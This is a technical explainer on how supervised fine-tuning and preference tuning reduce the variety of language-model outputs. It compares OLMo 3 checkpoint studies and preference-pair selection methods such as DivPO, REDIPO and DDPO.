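| Headers | 8.0% | 40.4% |
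| Lists | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| Stock opening | 6.8% | 32.4% |
| Stock closing | 10.0% | 30.4% |

Each model's outputs therefore show fairly stable patterns, which differ between models. Among models from five families released between 2024 and 2026, the average embedding distance between models fell by 10%, while differences in their use of formulaic closings rose by 169%. Embedding distance alone would have suggested that the models were becoming more alike.

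These figures can't show format collapse, though. They compare answers to the same prompt, whereas format collapse concerns one model's answers to different prompts.

### Testing whether format follows the request

The drop in format entropy, which the previous section computed on training data by type of request, can make that comparison. For a trained model, the developer subtracts the average entropy within a prompt from the entropy over all the outputs. Here are three imaginary models that each answer the soup, condolence and Suez Canal requests 20 times, with a choice of list, paragraphs or a single sentence:

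| Model's behaviour | Overall entropy | Average within a prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different format for each request, always the same one | 1.58 bits | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| A list every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A random format every time | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 |

Overall entropy alone would give the first and third models the same score, and entropy within a prompt alone would do the same for the first and second. Only the difference between the two entropies distinguishes the first model, which adapts, from both of the others. Small samples bias this difference slightly upwards, because 20 responses tend to underestimate the entropy within a prompt. With three equally common formats, the error is about 0.07 bits.

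The difference still doesn't measure whether the format suits the request. A model that wrote condolence notes as lists and recipes as a single sentence could also score 1.58. The developer should therefore write down the acceptable formats for each prompt before running the test, then report the share of responses that use one of them.

### A minimum set of measures

A developer who wants to detect both kinds of loss needs at least these measures, computed before and after tuning:

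| Aspect | Measure | Warning sign after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Share of responses with lists, headers, bold, and stock openings and closings, for each type of request | A feature becomes common where it has no use, such as headers in personal messages |
| Format | Overall entropy of format tags minus the average within a prompt | The difference falls |
| Format | Share of responses in an acceptable format | The share falls |
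| Content | Number of functionally different answers among 10 valid responses to each open-ended prompt | The number falls |
| Content | Mean embedding distance on text without Markdown, next to the distance between answers known to contain different ideas | The distance falls further below that reference |
| Both | Share of responses that pass the quality check | A change in variety comes with a change in this share |

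The Vendi Score can replace the mean distance if an effective number of distinct outputs is easier to explain. Distinct-n and the compression ratio are easy to compute and useful for finding repeated phrases, but low repetition is not evidence of varied answers. A parser can count most of the format features. Before using a classifier to count different answers, the developer should label about 100 pairs by hand and check that the classifier agrees, because what makes two condolence notes equivalent differs from what makes two riddles equivalent.

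## Finding where in training the variety was lost

When a model gives every answer the same layout, a developer can find where the variety was lost by measuring the model after each stage of training. Preference tuning may not be the cause, because most assistants go through SFT first and many go through reinforcement learning afterwards. If the SFT model already put bold headings on condolence notes, better preference pairs may not remove them.

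### Sampling from every checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, and developers normally keep one from the end of each training stage. The test is to sample from each checkpoint with the same prompts, settings and number of responses, then compute the measures from the previous section. If $D_0$ is the diversity of the base model and $D_s$ the diversity after stage $s$, the change at that stage, as a share of the base model's diversity, is

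$$\frac{D_s - D_{s-1}}{D_0}$$

These changes add up to the total loss, but they can understate the effect of a late stage, which has less variety left to remove. A stage that takes a model from 40% to 20% of the base model's diversity accounts for only 20 percentage points of the loss, but it removes half of the variety that remained. Dividing each change by $D_{s-1}$ gives this proportional loss, which is worth reporting as well.

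The base model is a poor reference for layout, so the developer can instead compare the SFT model's outputs with the responses in the SFT data for the same type of request.

This test shows when variety fell, but not why, because each stage changes both the method and the data. To find the cause, the developer has to rerun a stage with only one of them changed.

### Stage by stage through OLMo 3

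The most detailed published test of this kind is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras. They used 13 versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters each, all descended from one base model. The versions form three lineages:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data has about 2.3 million examples, all from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs follows, then reinforcement learning that rewards answers that pass an automatic check.
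- Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Their DPO data has about 260,000 pairs.
- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and removed the written-out reasoning before measuring diversity. Their main measure was the mean embedding distance between responses to the same prompt, so the results reflect differences in meaning rather than layout. The first two rows below are their averages, and the last two are averages of their results for groups of tasks. The open-ended group consists of general instructions, story writing, conversations about contested topics and real user queries.

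| Lineage and tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct, three summarisation tasks | −27 | −39 | 0 | 34% |
| Instruct, four open-ended tasks | −56 | −10 | −2 | 33% |

All changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

The −38 for Instruct is the net loss over two rounds of SFT, because Instruct SFT started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. The first round had removed 62 points, and the second raised diversity on average from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. DPO then removed 23 of those 62 points, more than a third, compared with 4 of 38 in the Think lineage.

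Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think having already collapsed before DPO, which left DPO little variety to remove. That is plausible, but the preference data differed too. The Instruct pairs included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Nobody trained both SFT models on the same pairs, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The average also hides differences between tasks. In summarisation, the Instruct lineage lost most of its diversity at DPO. On open-ended requests, which are closer to a condolence note, it lost far more at SFT. The wider range of SFT sources hardly helped there either, as the model had about 40% of the base model's diversity on the four open-ended tasks after Think SFT and 44% after Instruct SFT.

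RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but their output was much worse than that of the fully trained models. They solved 50 to 61% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for the final Instruct model. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while the fully trained models' stories won 97% of comparisons.

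During SFT, the Think lineage's score for varied wording on story writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance, which measures how much the stories differ in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who had measured only wording would have concluded that SFT made the stories more varied.

### Removed errors and real narrowing

Losing variety is not a problem when the lost responses were wrong. If a base model gives 16 different responses to an arithmetic problem and 8 are wrong, training that removes the wrong ones will lower diversity. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check. They computed the embedding distance once over all the responses and once over only the correct ones.

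On GSM8K, the base model's distance was 0.172 over all responses and 0.135 over the correct ones. For the final Think model the figures were 0.051 and 0.050. Discarding wrong answers explains part of the drop, but correct answers had also become much more alike. The paper gives these shares of the drop as real narrowing:

| Task | Share due to narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements on form) | 83% |
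| Three mathematics tasks | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

These shares are uncertain, since dividing one drop by the other in the paper's averages gives about 65% for MBPP, not 38%. The high figure for IFEval matters most for format, because it includes only responses that met the stated requirement, and those still became more alike.

Sampling 16 answers and keeping the most frequent one is a common way to raise accuracy, but it helps less when a model's correct answers are less varied. On GSM8K, this kind of voting added 24 points for the base model and 0.4 points for the final Think model, whose samples were nearly identical. The difference remains when accuracy is equal. An RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning turned off both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were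 twice as diverse. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model.

When no program can check the answers, judging the quality of each checkpoint's outputs gives a rougher version of the split. A language model judge preferred the Instruct lineage's summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles to the reference summaries 20% of the time after SFT and 95% of the time after DPO. DPO removed 53 points of diversity on this task, the largest DPO loss on any of the summarisation tasks, and some of that diversity probably came from bad summaries.

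The same split works for layout if the developer has listed the acceptable formats for each prompt. Suppose the SFT model writes 20 condolence notes: 8 in plain paragraphs, 6 as letters with a salutation, and 6 in bullets. After DPO, all 20 are letters. The effective number of formats has fallen from 3.0 to 1. Counting only the acceptable formats, paragraphs and letters, it has fallen from 2.0 to 1. About half of the drop therefore comes from removing bullets, which is an improvement, and the other half is narrowing among acceptable formats. That narrowing matters only if anyone minds receiving a letter every time.

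### Why other studies blame other stages

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reaches a different verdict, that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not. Liu, an independent researcher, sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and grouped them by the word pairs they shared. The measure is the share of questions for which all ten answers fall into one group. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the problem starts even before SFT. They sampled 50 responses to each of the 100 open-ended queries that Jiang and colleagues used, and computed the average embedding similarity:

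| Study and model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B Think | Distance, % of base | 100 | 38 | 34 |
| Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Distance, % of base | 100 | 62 | 39 |
| Liu, Zephyr | Questions with a single group | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Fortier and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B | Similarity | not comparable | 0.790 | 0.822 |
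| Fortier and colleagues, Tulu 3.1 8B | Similarity | not comparable | 0.706 | 0.802 |

Zephyr is a chat model built on Mistral-7B, and Tulu 3.1 is built on Llama 3.1. Higher numbers mean less variety in the last three rows and more in the first two.

Part of the disagreement comes from how variety is measured. Liu's figure registers only total collapse, so if SFT reduced ten different answers to two and DPO then merged those two, the figure would show the whole loss at the DPO stage. Liu also measured how uncertain the model was about each next token, which can fall gradually. By that measure, SFT accounted for about 30% of the loss and DPO for 70%.

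The method used to group answers affects the result even more than the training stage does. In Liu's main test on 790 questions, all the answers fell into a single group for 40% of questions when grouped by shared words and 79% when grouped by embeddings. The two studies' measures also give opposite impressions of almost the same model. Liu found a single group for only 0.5% of questions with the fully trained Tulu 3 and concluded that it had hardly collapsed, while Fortier and colleagues found that similarity rose markedly during Tulu's DPO stage.

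Fortier and colleagues interpret their table as showing that convergence is already established after SFT and that later stages add modestly to it. This fits OLMo better than Tulu. If embedding distance is one minus similarity, DPO removed about 15% of the distance remaining after SFT in OLMo 3 7B and 33% in Tulu. The table can't show how much SFT itself removed, because it has no comparable figure for the base model. For these queries, Schaeffer and colleagues give a similarity of about 0.7 as a reference point for answers with different ideas. If the two sets of embeddings are comparable, Tulu was close to that level after SFT, and most of its visible repetition came with DPO.

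The training data explains much of the rest. TruthfulQA is one of the 15 tasks in the OLMo study, so the lineages can be compared on the questions Liu used. Instruct lost 8 points at SFT and 48 at DPO, which resembles Liu's result for Zephyr. Think lost 66 at SFT and 13 at DPO, with the same questions and sequence of methods but different data. Model family also matters. The share of questions with a single group rose from 1.0% in the base version of Qwen3-14B to 28.5% in the tuned version, far above either Zephyr or Tulu. That comparison has no intermediate checkpoints, so it can't show at which stage the rise occurred.

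### Can SFT create a habit, or only reveal one?

Fortier and colleagues tested where converging ideas come from by fine-tuning a Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 1,000 examples. These included 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [thing]", none about the test topics. The tuned model strongly favoured one image for most topics, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia, although the examples contained neither. Next they added one metaphor for each test topic. An image the model already favoured appeared in 48 to 92% of outputs when the added metaphor used it, but the model ignored implausible metaphors such as "Time is a sandwich".

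They conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own follow-up weakens the claim that SFT can't introduce it, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies, still under 1% of the data. They also note that they never tested broad changes to the SFT data, the kind that separate Think from Instruct.

Thirty examples were enough to teach the model a sentence pattern that it then used for new topics. The paper treats this as part of the set-up, but it may be the more telling result about format. The comparison is uneven, since the model saw 30 examples of the pattern and one of the sandwich. Still, the result suggests that a small SFT set can determine the form of an answer while pretraining still supplies the ideas.

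*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gives a reason to expect SFT to work in both directions. Its measure is the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people write a note as prose half the time and as a letter half the time, the collision probability is 0.50. A model that writes 90% letters has 0.82, or 1.64 times as much. The paper proves that the gap between a model $q$ and its target $p$ is limited by how well the model has learned the target:

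$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

If a model is within 0.01 of its target on the right-hand divergence, their collision probabilities can therefore differ by at most 0.1. A model that fits its training data closely must produce outputs about as varied as that data.

In experiments on four small instruction-tuned models, collision ratios on programming problems started between 0.74 and 1.64 times the human level, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved them towards 1 from both sides. On survey questions, three of the four models started at 1.6 to 2.9 and also came close to 1. These models had already been through their developers' full training, so later SFT can restore variety that an earlier stage removed. However, the data was unusually well suited to this because it included many people's answers to the same question, whereas ordinary SFT data often has one response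 per prompt.

SFT moves a model from the preferences it learned in pretraining towards the level of variety in the SFT examples. DPO then reduces the model's remaining variety by an amount that depends on the preference pairs and on how much there is after SFT. Together, these studies don't support a general rule that SFT or DPO causes the loss.

### Ruling out causes at inference

Before changing any data, the developer should check whether the way the model is run is causing the uniformity. Sampling temperature is the simplest possible cause to check, though it is seldom responsible. When Liu raised it from 0.3 to 1.5, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 62% to 38%, so most of the repetition remained. For the OLMo base model, moving from its recommended settings to the study's lower temperature reduced embedding distance by 11%, which is small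 compared with a 62% loss.

The chat template can reduce the variety of a model's output. In *The Price of Format*, the random news items a model generated covered more topics without the template. The model's weights were the same either way, so training had not erased the other topics. A developer can repeat this test on any tuned checkpoint. If variety returns without the template, the model has learned to produce narrower output after the markers that open an assistant's turn.

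Base models need a matching control, because people usually run them without a template. Fortier and colleagues asked three base models for metaphors, with and without the words "Sure! Happy to help." before the request. The Llama base model compared time to many things without that line, but 87% of its metaphors used a river when the line was added. Some of the apparent drop between a base model and its SFT version may therefore come from prompting only the SFT version as an assistant.

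A request for structured output is another possible cause, and it is easy to introduce by accident because JSON is convenient to parse. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models for one-word answers to 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", in plain chat and in several data formats. Parikh measured surprisal, which is low when a model gives the same answers as other models. Just asking for JSON lowered average surprisal from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. For the prompt "Pick a word", the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% to 64% of answers.

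The effect depends on the format requested. XML had nearly the same effect as JSON, while YAML and CSV had no significant effect over the whole set of prompts. Square brackets around the answer made models slightly less alike. Forcing valid JSON during token selection added almost nothing to the effect of asking for it.

But surprisal compares a model with other models, and a developer looking for lost variety usually cares about one model's own samples. Parikh found little change in the variety of those samples. The number of different answers divided by the number of samples went from 0.42 to 0.39. Only six of the 44 models had a significant change in surprisal on their own. The frequency of an individual answer could still change greatly, as when Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in chat and always did in JSON. A test of a chat product should therefore use plain chat, and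 a product that returns JSON needs a separate test.

In reasoning models, the written-out reasoning might also make the answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, so that the Think models answered without reasoning first. They report that diversity did not recover. Their results support this on 12 of the 15 tasks, where average distance stayed at 0.118. On the three summarisation tasks it roughly doubled, from 0.161 to 0.323 on one of them. The summaries also got worse, and the share that beat the reference on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles fell from 98% to 50%. Some of the added variety is probably poor writing, so turning off reasoning is not a usable fix even for summarisation.

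### Which data to change

If the uniformity survives those checks, the developer can trace one unwanted feature through the stages. Here are four invented patterns for the share of personal messages with a heading:

| In the SFT data | After SFT | After DPO | What to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 60% | The preference pairs |
| 70% | 68% | 72% | The SFT responses |
| 40% | 38% | 75% | Both |
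| 5% | 45% | 50% | The mix of SFT requests |

In the top row, the SFT model still writes plain messages, and DPO then trains it not to. Repairing the preference data is most likely to work in this case, and the SFT checkpoint is a good place to restart training. Zhang and colleagues' offline DPO run is a milder, real example: lists appeared in 27% of responses after SFT and 45% after DPO.

In the second row, DPO adds almost nothing, so closing its format gap won't remove the headings. Pairs that favour plain messages could in theory reverse the pattern, but they are hard to collect from the model itself. If only 1% of its messages lack a heading, five samples for a prompt will include a plain one about 5% of the time, so the judge will rarely have one to choose. It makes more sense to rewrite the SFT responses or add plain messages written by people or other models. Karouzos and colleagues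 recommend drawing SFT data from several models with different training instead of one or two. Their open-ended results only weakly support that advice, and a developer should check that the new sources really differ in layout.

The bottom row shows a failure of generalisation. The personal messages in the SFT data are fine, but there may be so few of them that the model lays out its own messages like recipes and explanations. Adding more personal messages should help more than editing the existing ones.

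The preference pairs still need auditing after the SFT data is changed. In the OLMo Instruct lineage, the second round of SFT raised average diversity by 24 points, and the two later stages lowered it by 28. A model trained on varied SFT data and then on lopsided pairs can end up with as little diversity as one trained on uniform SFT data.

When the pattern is unclear, a small crossover experiment gives better evidence than the checkpoints alone. The developer trains two SFT models, one on the original data and one on revised data, then runs DPO on each model twice, once with the original preference pairs and once with pairs that have no format gap. If headings disappear in both runs with the new pairs, the preference data caused the problem. If they disappear only in the two runs that start from the revised SFT model, the SFT data caused it. If they disappear only in the run with both changes,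 either stage was enough to cause the problem alone.

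## Selecting pairs so that chosen responses vary

If a model loses variety during preference tuning, its developer can often change the outcome by pairing the same responses differently. For many preference datasets, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and a rule selects two to keep. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen, et al., 2025) describes the usual rule, which makes the highest-scoring response the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

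Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one magnifies any small bias in the reward model. Suppose that half of the responses are lists, that scores are normally distributed, and that lists score half a standard deviation higher than prose on average. If the developer pairs two responses at random, about 57% of the chosen responses and 43% of the rejected ones are lists, a gap of 14 points. If the developer instead takes the best and worst of eight lists and eight prose responses, with the same reward model, the shares are about 72% and 28%, a gap of 44 points.

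The rule also keeps good alternatives from being chosen. If three condolence notes score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, only the first can be a chosen response, although the scores are too close to be good evidence of which note is best. Lanchantin and colleagues want training to make good responses more likely than poor ones and all the good responses about equally likely, but the usual rule does nothing for the second goal.

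### DivPO: a rare good response against a common poor one

Their method, DivPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes only how the developer picks the pairs:

1. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The developer sets a threshold $\rho$, a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Responses within $\rho$ of the highest score form the good group, and responses within $\rho$ of the lowest score form the poor group.
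3. The most diverse response in the good group becomes the chosen response. The least diverse response in the poor group becomes the rejected one.

At a threshold of 0% this is the usual rule, and at 50% every response belongs to a group.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways of deciding which response is most diverse. The first treats a response as more diverse if the model gave it a lower probability. The second counts how often each response's words occur across the group. The third asks a language model to pick the most and least unusual responses.

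The first measure, log-probability, takes the least compute. But a response's total log-probability falls with every added token, so among ordinary chat responses the "rarest" will often be the longest, and the chosen and rejected responses will then differ in length. Dividing by the number of tokens avoids most of this problem. Lanchantin and colleagues divided by length in one of their two tasks and used the total in the other, where every answer was supposed to have five words.

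In the first task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person, giving a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in JSON. Before training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Every valid JSON output had a reward of 1, so DivPO paired rare valid personas with common valid ones, plus some valid outputs with invalid ones to protect quality. Ordinary DPO only paired valid outputs with invalid ones. Each model then produced 10,000 outputs. The last two columns are averages over the three attributes, and the last one is calculated from the other two:

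| Training | Valid outputs | Different values, as a share of valid outputs | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,551 | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO | 9,925 | 20.4% | about 2,000 |
| DivPO, word frequency | 9,873 | 45.0% | about 4,400 |
| Online DPO | 9,999 | 8.5% | about 850 |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 9,980 | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

The 45.6% gain that the paper highlights is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows. Online DivPO produced over six times as many different values as online DPO.

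It is less clear whether ordinary DPO reduced variety. Its share of different values is lower than the starting model's, but it produced more than twice as many valid outputs, and this share naturally falls as a sample grows. Online DPO, which trains on fresh samples from the current model, scored lower on both the share and the count, so it did lose variety. No name earned a higher reward than another, so the reward can't explain the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues point to a feedback loop, in which a less varied model writes less varied training data for itself. The size of the effect is uncertain because the online DPO model trained for 400 steps and the offline one for only 50.

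The second task asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 5,000 training titles, then tested the trained models on 1,000 new titles with 16 answers each. These are the results with the probability criterion:

| Training | Different words out of 80 | Reward score | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
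| None | 47.8 | 0.1178 | |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, 10% threshold | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, 20% threshold | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, 30% threshold | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, 50% threshold | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 39.7% |

The threshold controls a trade-off between variety and reward. At 30%, DivPO used 75% more distinct words than DPO, and its reward was about 6% lower. At 10% and 20%, its outputs were more varied than DPO's but less varied than the starting model's. The other two criteria gave smaller gains at 30%, with 43.7 distinct words for word frequency and 42.3 for the language model.

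The gain was smaller in full stories, where DivPO's 16 stories per title had 15% more distinct words than DPO's at the same threshold. The DivPO model supplied only the keywords for these stories, and the starting model, without DivPO training, turned them into paragraphs. All three tasks also fixed the layout in the prompt, so they did not test whether DivPO varies format.

### REDIPO: recovering answers from the base model

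DivPO can only select from what the model writes. A kind of answer with a 1% probability has about a 63% chance of appearing in 100 samples, but only about a 15% chance in 16. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) therefore introduces REDIPO, a method that adds candidates from the base model, which still produces many answers that the instruct model (the version tuned as an assistant) has almost stopped giving.

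For each prompt, the researchers draw 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the instruct model. Base responses often fail to follow instructions or trail off, so the instruct model is prompted to rewrite each one in its own style while keeping the topic, answer, stance, tone and facts. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and found that the topic was fully or partly preserved in 28 for OLMo-3-7B, 26 for Llama-3.1-8B and 21 for Qwen3-4B. They attribute the lower Qwen figure to base responses that were already empty or incoherent.

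A language model then removes unsafe responses, and a reward model scores how well the rest follow the instruction. The reward filter drops any response that scores below 85% of the instruct model's average for that prompt. This removed between 48% and 59% of the scored responses. Prompts with fewer than ten responses left, or fewer than two from the base model, are also dropped. Because reward scores have no fixed range, the average can be negative. In that case, 85% of the average is higher than the average itself, so the filter would reject some above-average responses. Setting the cutoff a fixed amount below the average would avoid this.

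The method then gives each remaining response a marginal diversity score:

$$D(r_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\, \cos\big(E(r_i), E(r_j)\big)$$

Here $E(r)$ is the embedding of response $r$. The score depends only on the most similar other response, so two nearly identical notes about a fishing trip would both score close to zero, even if no other response in the pool were about fishing. If the score were the average distance to the other responses, both notes would score high.

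Finally, REDIPO pairs responses whose reward scores are within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of each other and labels the one with higher marginal diversity as chosen. Because the two rewards are similar, the label mostly reflects diversity rather than quality. For each prompt, the method keeps the 25% of pairs with the largest difference in diversity and caps how often any one response can appear. Ordinary DPO then trains the instruct model on these pairs.

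Samuel and colleagues took 5,535 open-ended prompts from a public dataset and tested the trained models on NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers differ in a way that matters to a user:

| Model | Base | Instruct | DPO | DivPO | REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

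REDIPO recovered between 55% and 72% of the difference between the instruct and base models. Using the system prompt to ask the three instruct models for unusual answers helped much less, with average scores of 3.75, 6.34 and 5.21. DivPO had no measurable benefit on any of the three models.

The costs were modest in most tests. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10, IFEval checks requirements such as length and layout, and HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. Each cell gives the instruct model's score, then REDIPO's:

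| Model | MT-Bench | IFEval | HarmBench (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 / 7.04 | 81.7% / 81.2% | 4.2% / 2.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 6.92 / 6.96 | 82.3% / 84.3% | 10.4% / 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.48 / 6.59 | 74.3% / 68.4% | 22.5% / 19.2% |

The improvements in safety are within the margins of error, and each result comes from a single training run. Llama's drop of almost six points on IFEval is the most relevant drawback here, because a model that ignores stated requirements will also ignore some requests for a different layout. But DPO and DivPO scored even lower on that test, at 64.5% and 60.4%.

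Samuel and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using OLMo-3-7B. With randomly selected pairs, the NoveltyBench score fell from 7.43 to 5.76, almost the instruct model's level. It fell to 6.64 without rewriting, 7.21 without the reward filter, and 7.18 without the reward tolerance. Choosing pairs by diversity therefore accounts for most of the gain. They did not test REDIPO on the instruct model's responses alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the base model contributed.

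That omission matters because the base model's responses are the main new addition. Other work supports the idea that preference training can only reward variety that already exists. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) introduces variety even earlier, through further pretraining on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning, on the grounds that reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already produce. The problem may also be worse in larger models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, stories from instruction-tuned models became less varied as model size increased. REDIPO has only been tested on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

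### One pool under three rules

An invented pool of six condolence notes shows how the rules differ. Higher diversity means that a note is less like the others:

| Response | Reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The usual rule pairs A, the chosen response, with F, the rejected one. It leaves C out of training, although C is nearly as good as A and much less common. F is also the most unusual note in the pool, so the model learns to avoid unusual notes as well as poor ones.

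The rewards span a range of 0.60, so a DivPO threshold of 25% equals 0.15. The good group therefore includes every note with a reward of at least 0.75 (A, B and C), and the poor group includes every note with a reward of at most 0.45 (E and F). DivPO selects C, the most diverse good note, as the chosen response and E, the least diverse poor note, as the rejected one.

For REDIPO, the average reward of all six notes can stand in for the instruct model's average. It is 0.645, and 85% of that is about 0.55, so E and F drop out. With a reward tolerance of 0.1, the possible pairs are A with B, A with C, and B with C. A and C differ most in diversity, so C is chosen over A. This pair teaches the model to prefer C to a note with a slightly higher reward, whereas in the DivPO pair C is also much better in quality.

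The example simplifies both methods. It uses one fixed diversity score for each response, but both methods recalculate diversity within the group being compared. REDIPO would also discard a prompt with only six responses. It can keep many pairs for one prompt, while DivPO keeps one.

### Why DivPO helped in one paper and not in another

Both groups trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DivPO, so the choice of model doesn't explain the different results. Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single narrow task, such as inventing people or listing keywords, whereas Samuel and colleagues trained on thousands of unrelated prompts and tested on a separate benchmark, which requires the model to generalise.

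The two papers also measured diversity differently. A model can use rarer words and still give the same answer. When asked to invent a monster for a game about a magical underground world, Qwen3-4B trained with DivPO produced the Glimmerwisp, Glimmermaw, Glimmerwraith and Glimmerhollow, all glowing or translucent creatures linked to lost children. These answers would get some credit for diversity under a measure based on unusual words, but very little under NoveltyBench, by design.

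The settings could also have contributed to the failure. Samuel and colleagues describe splitting the candidates into high- and low-reward groups but give no threshold, and in the keyword task DivPO needed a threshold of 30% to beat the starting model. They also drew 16 samples from each model per prompt, compared with 100 in the keyword task, so there were fewer rare answers to choose from. In describing the DivPO runs, they don't say whether those runs could use the base model's responses. If so, missing candidates would be a weaker explanation for the failure.

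A third test gave a result between the other two. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) applied DivPO to stories that people had written on Reddit. Diversity was usually slightly higher than with DPO, and quality often was too. Both this team and Samuel's were comparing DivPO with their own methods, so neither had much reason to tune it. On current evidence, DivPO is a reasonable choice for a narrow task with a large pool of candidates, but there is little reason to expect it to restore variety across a general assistant's responses.

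### Weighting the loss by diversity

Instead of discarding pairs, a developer can keep them all and give some more weight. Chung and colleagues call their version diversified DPO, or DDPO. It multiplies the loss on each pair by $\delta(y_w)$, the deviation of the chosen response, which is its average embedding distance from the other responses to the same prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\delta(y_w)\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

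The method rescales the weights for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the average is 1. This requires at least three responses per prompt, because with only two, both have the same deviation. The method therefore can't be used on the many datasets that have a single pair per prompt.

The density-ratio argument from the section on fixed formats shows what the weights do. Each weight multiplies the chance that a response appears as the chosen one, so the optimum becomes

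$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\delta(y)\,\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, doubling a response's weight multiplies its odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A response with a weight of 0 has zero probability, however good it is. Real training stops far short of these extremes, but the formula is consistent with a problem Chung and colleagues found. When each prompt had at most four responses, the quality of DDPO's stories fell, and they suspected that the zero weights were the cause. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to DPO's level but lost some of the added diversity.

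The main experiments by Chung and colleagues used about 421,000 Reddit stories, with upvotes as the measure of quality, and two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. DDPO increased diversity over DPO with little loss of quality in most versions. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports 23% more diversity and 5% lower quality. ORPO showed a similar pattern when Chung and colleagues weighted it in the same way. None of the methods in this section has been tested with SimPO, but like SimPO, ORPO has no reference model, so its result is the closest evidence.

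In a blind comparison of sets of four stories, five of the paper's authors judged DDPO's set more diverse than DPO's in 62% of cases and less diverse in 26%. They hardly agreed with one another on this question (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.12). They judged DDPO's set more diverse than GPT-4o's every time.

Samuel and colleagues compared DDPO with REDIPO on Qwen3-4B, using 5,500 of the same Reddit prompts:

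| Measure | Instruct model | DDPO | REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 2.56 | 6.83 | 5.88 |
| MT-Bench | 7.45 | 5.29 | 7.38 |
| IFEval | 81.7% | 56.6% | 81.7% |
| HarmBench (lower is better) | 4.2% | 29.6% | 7.5% |

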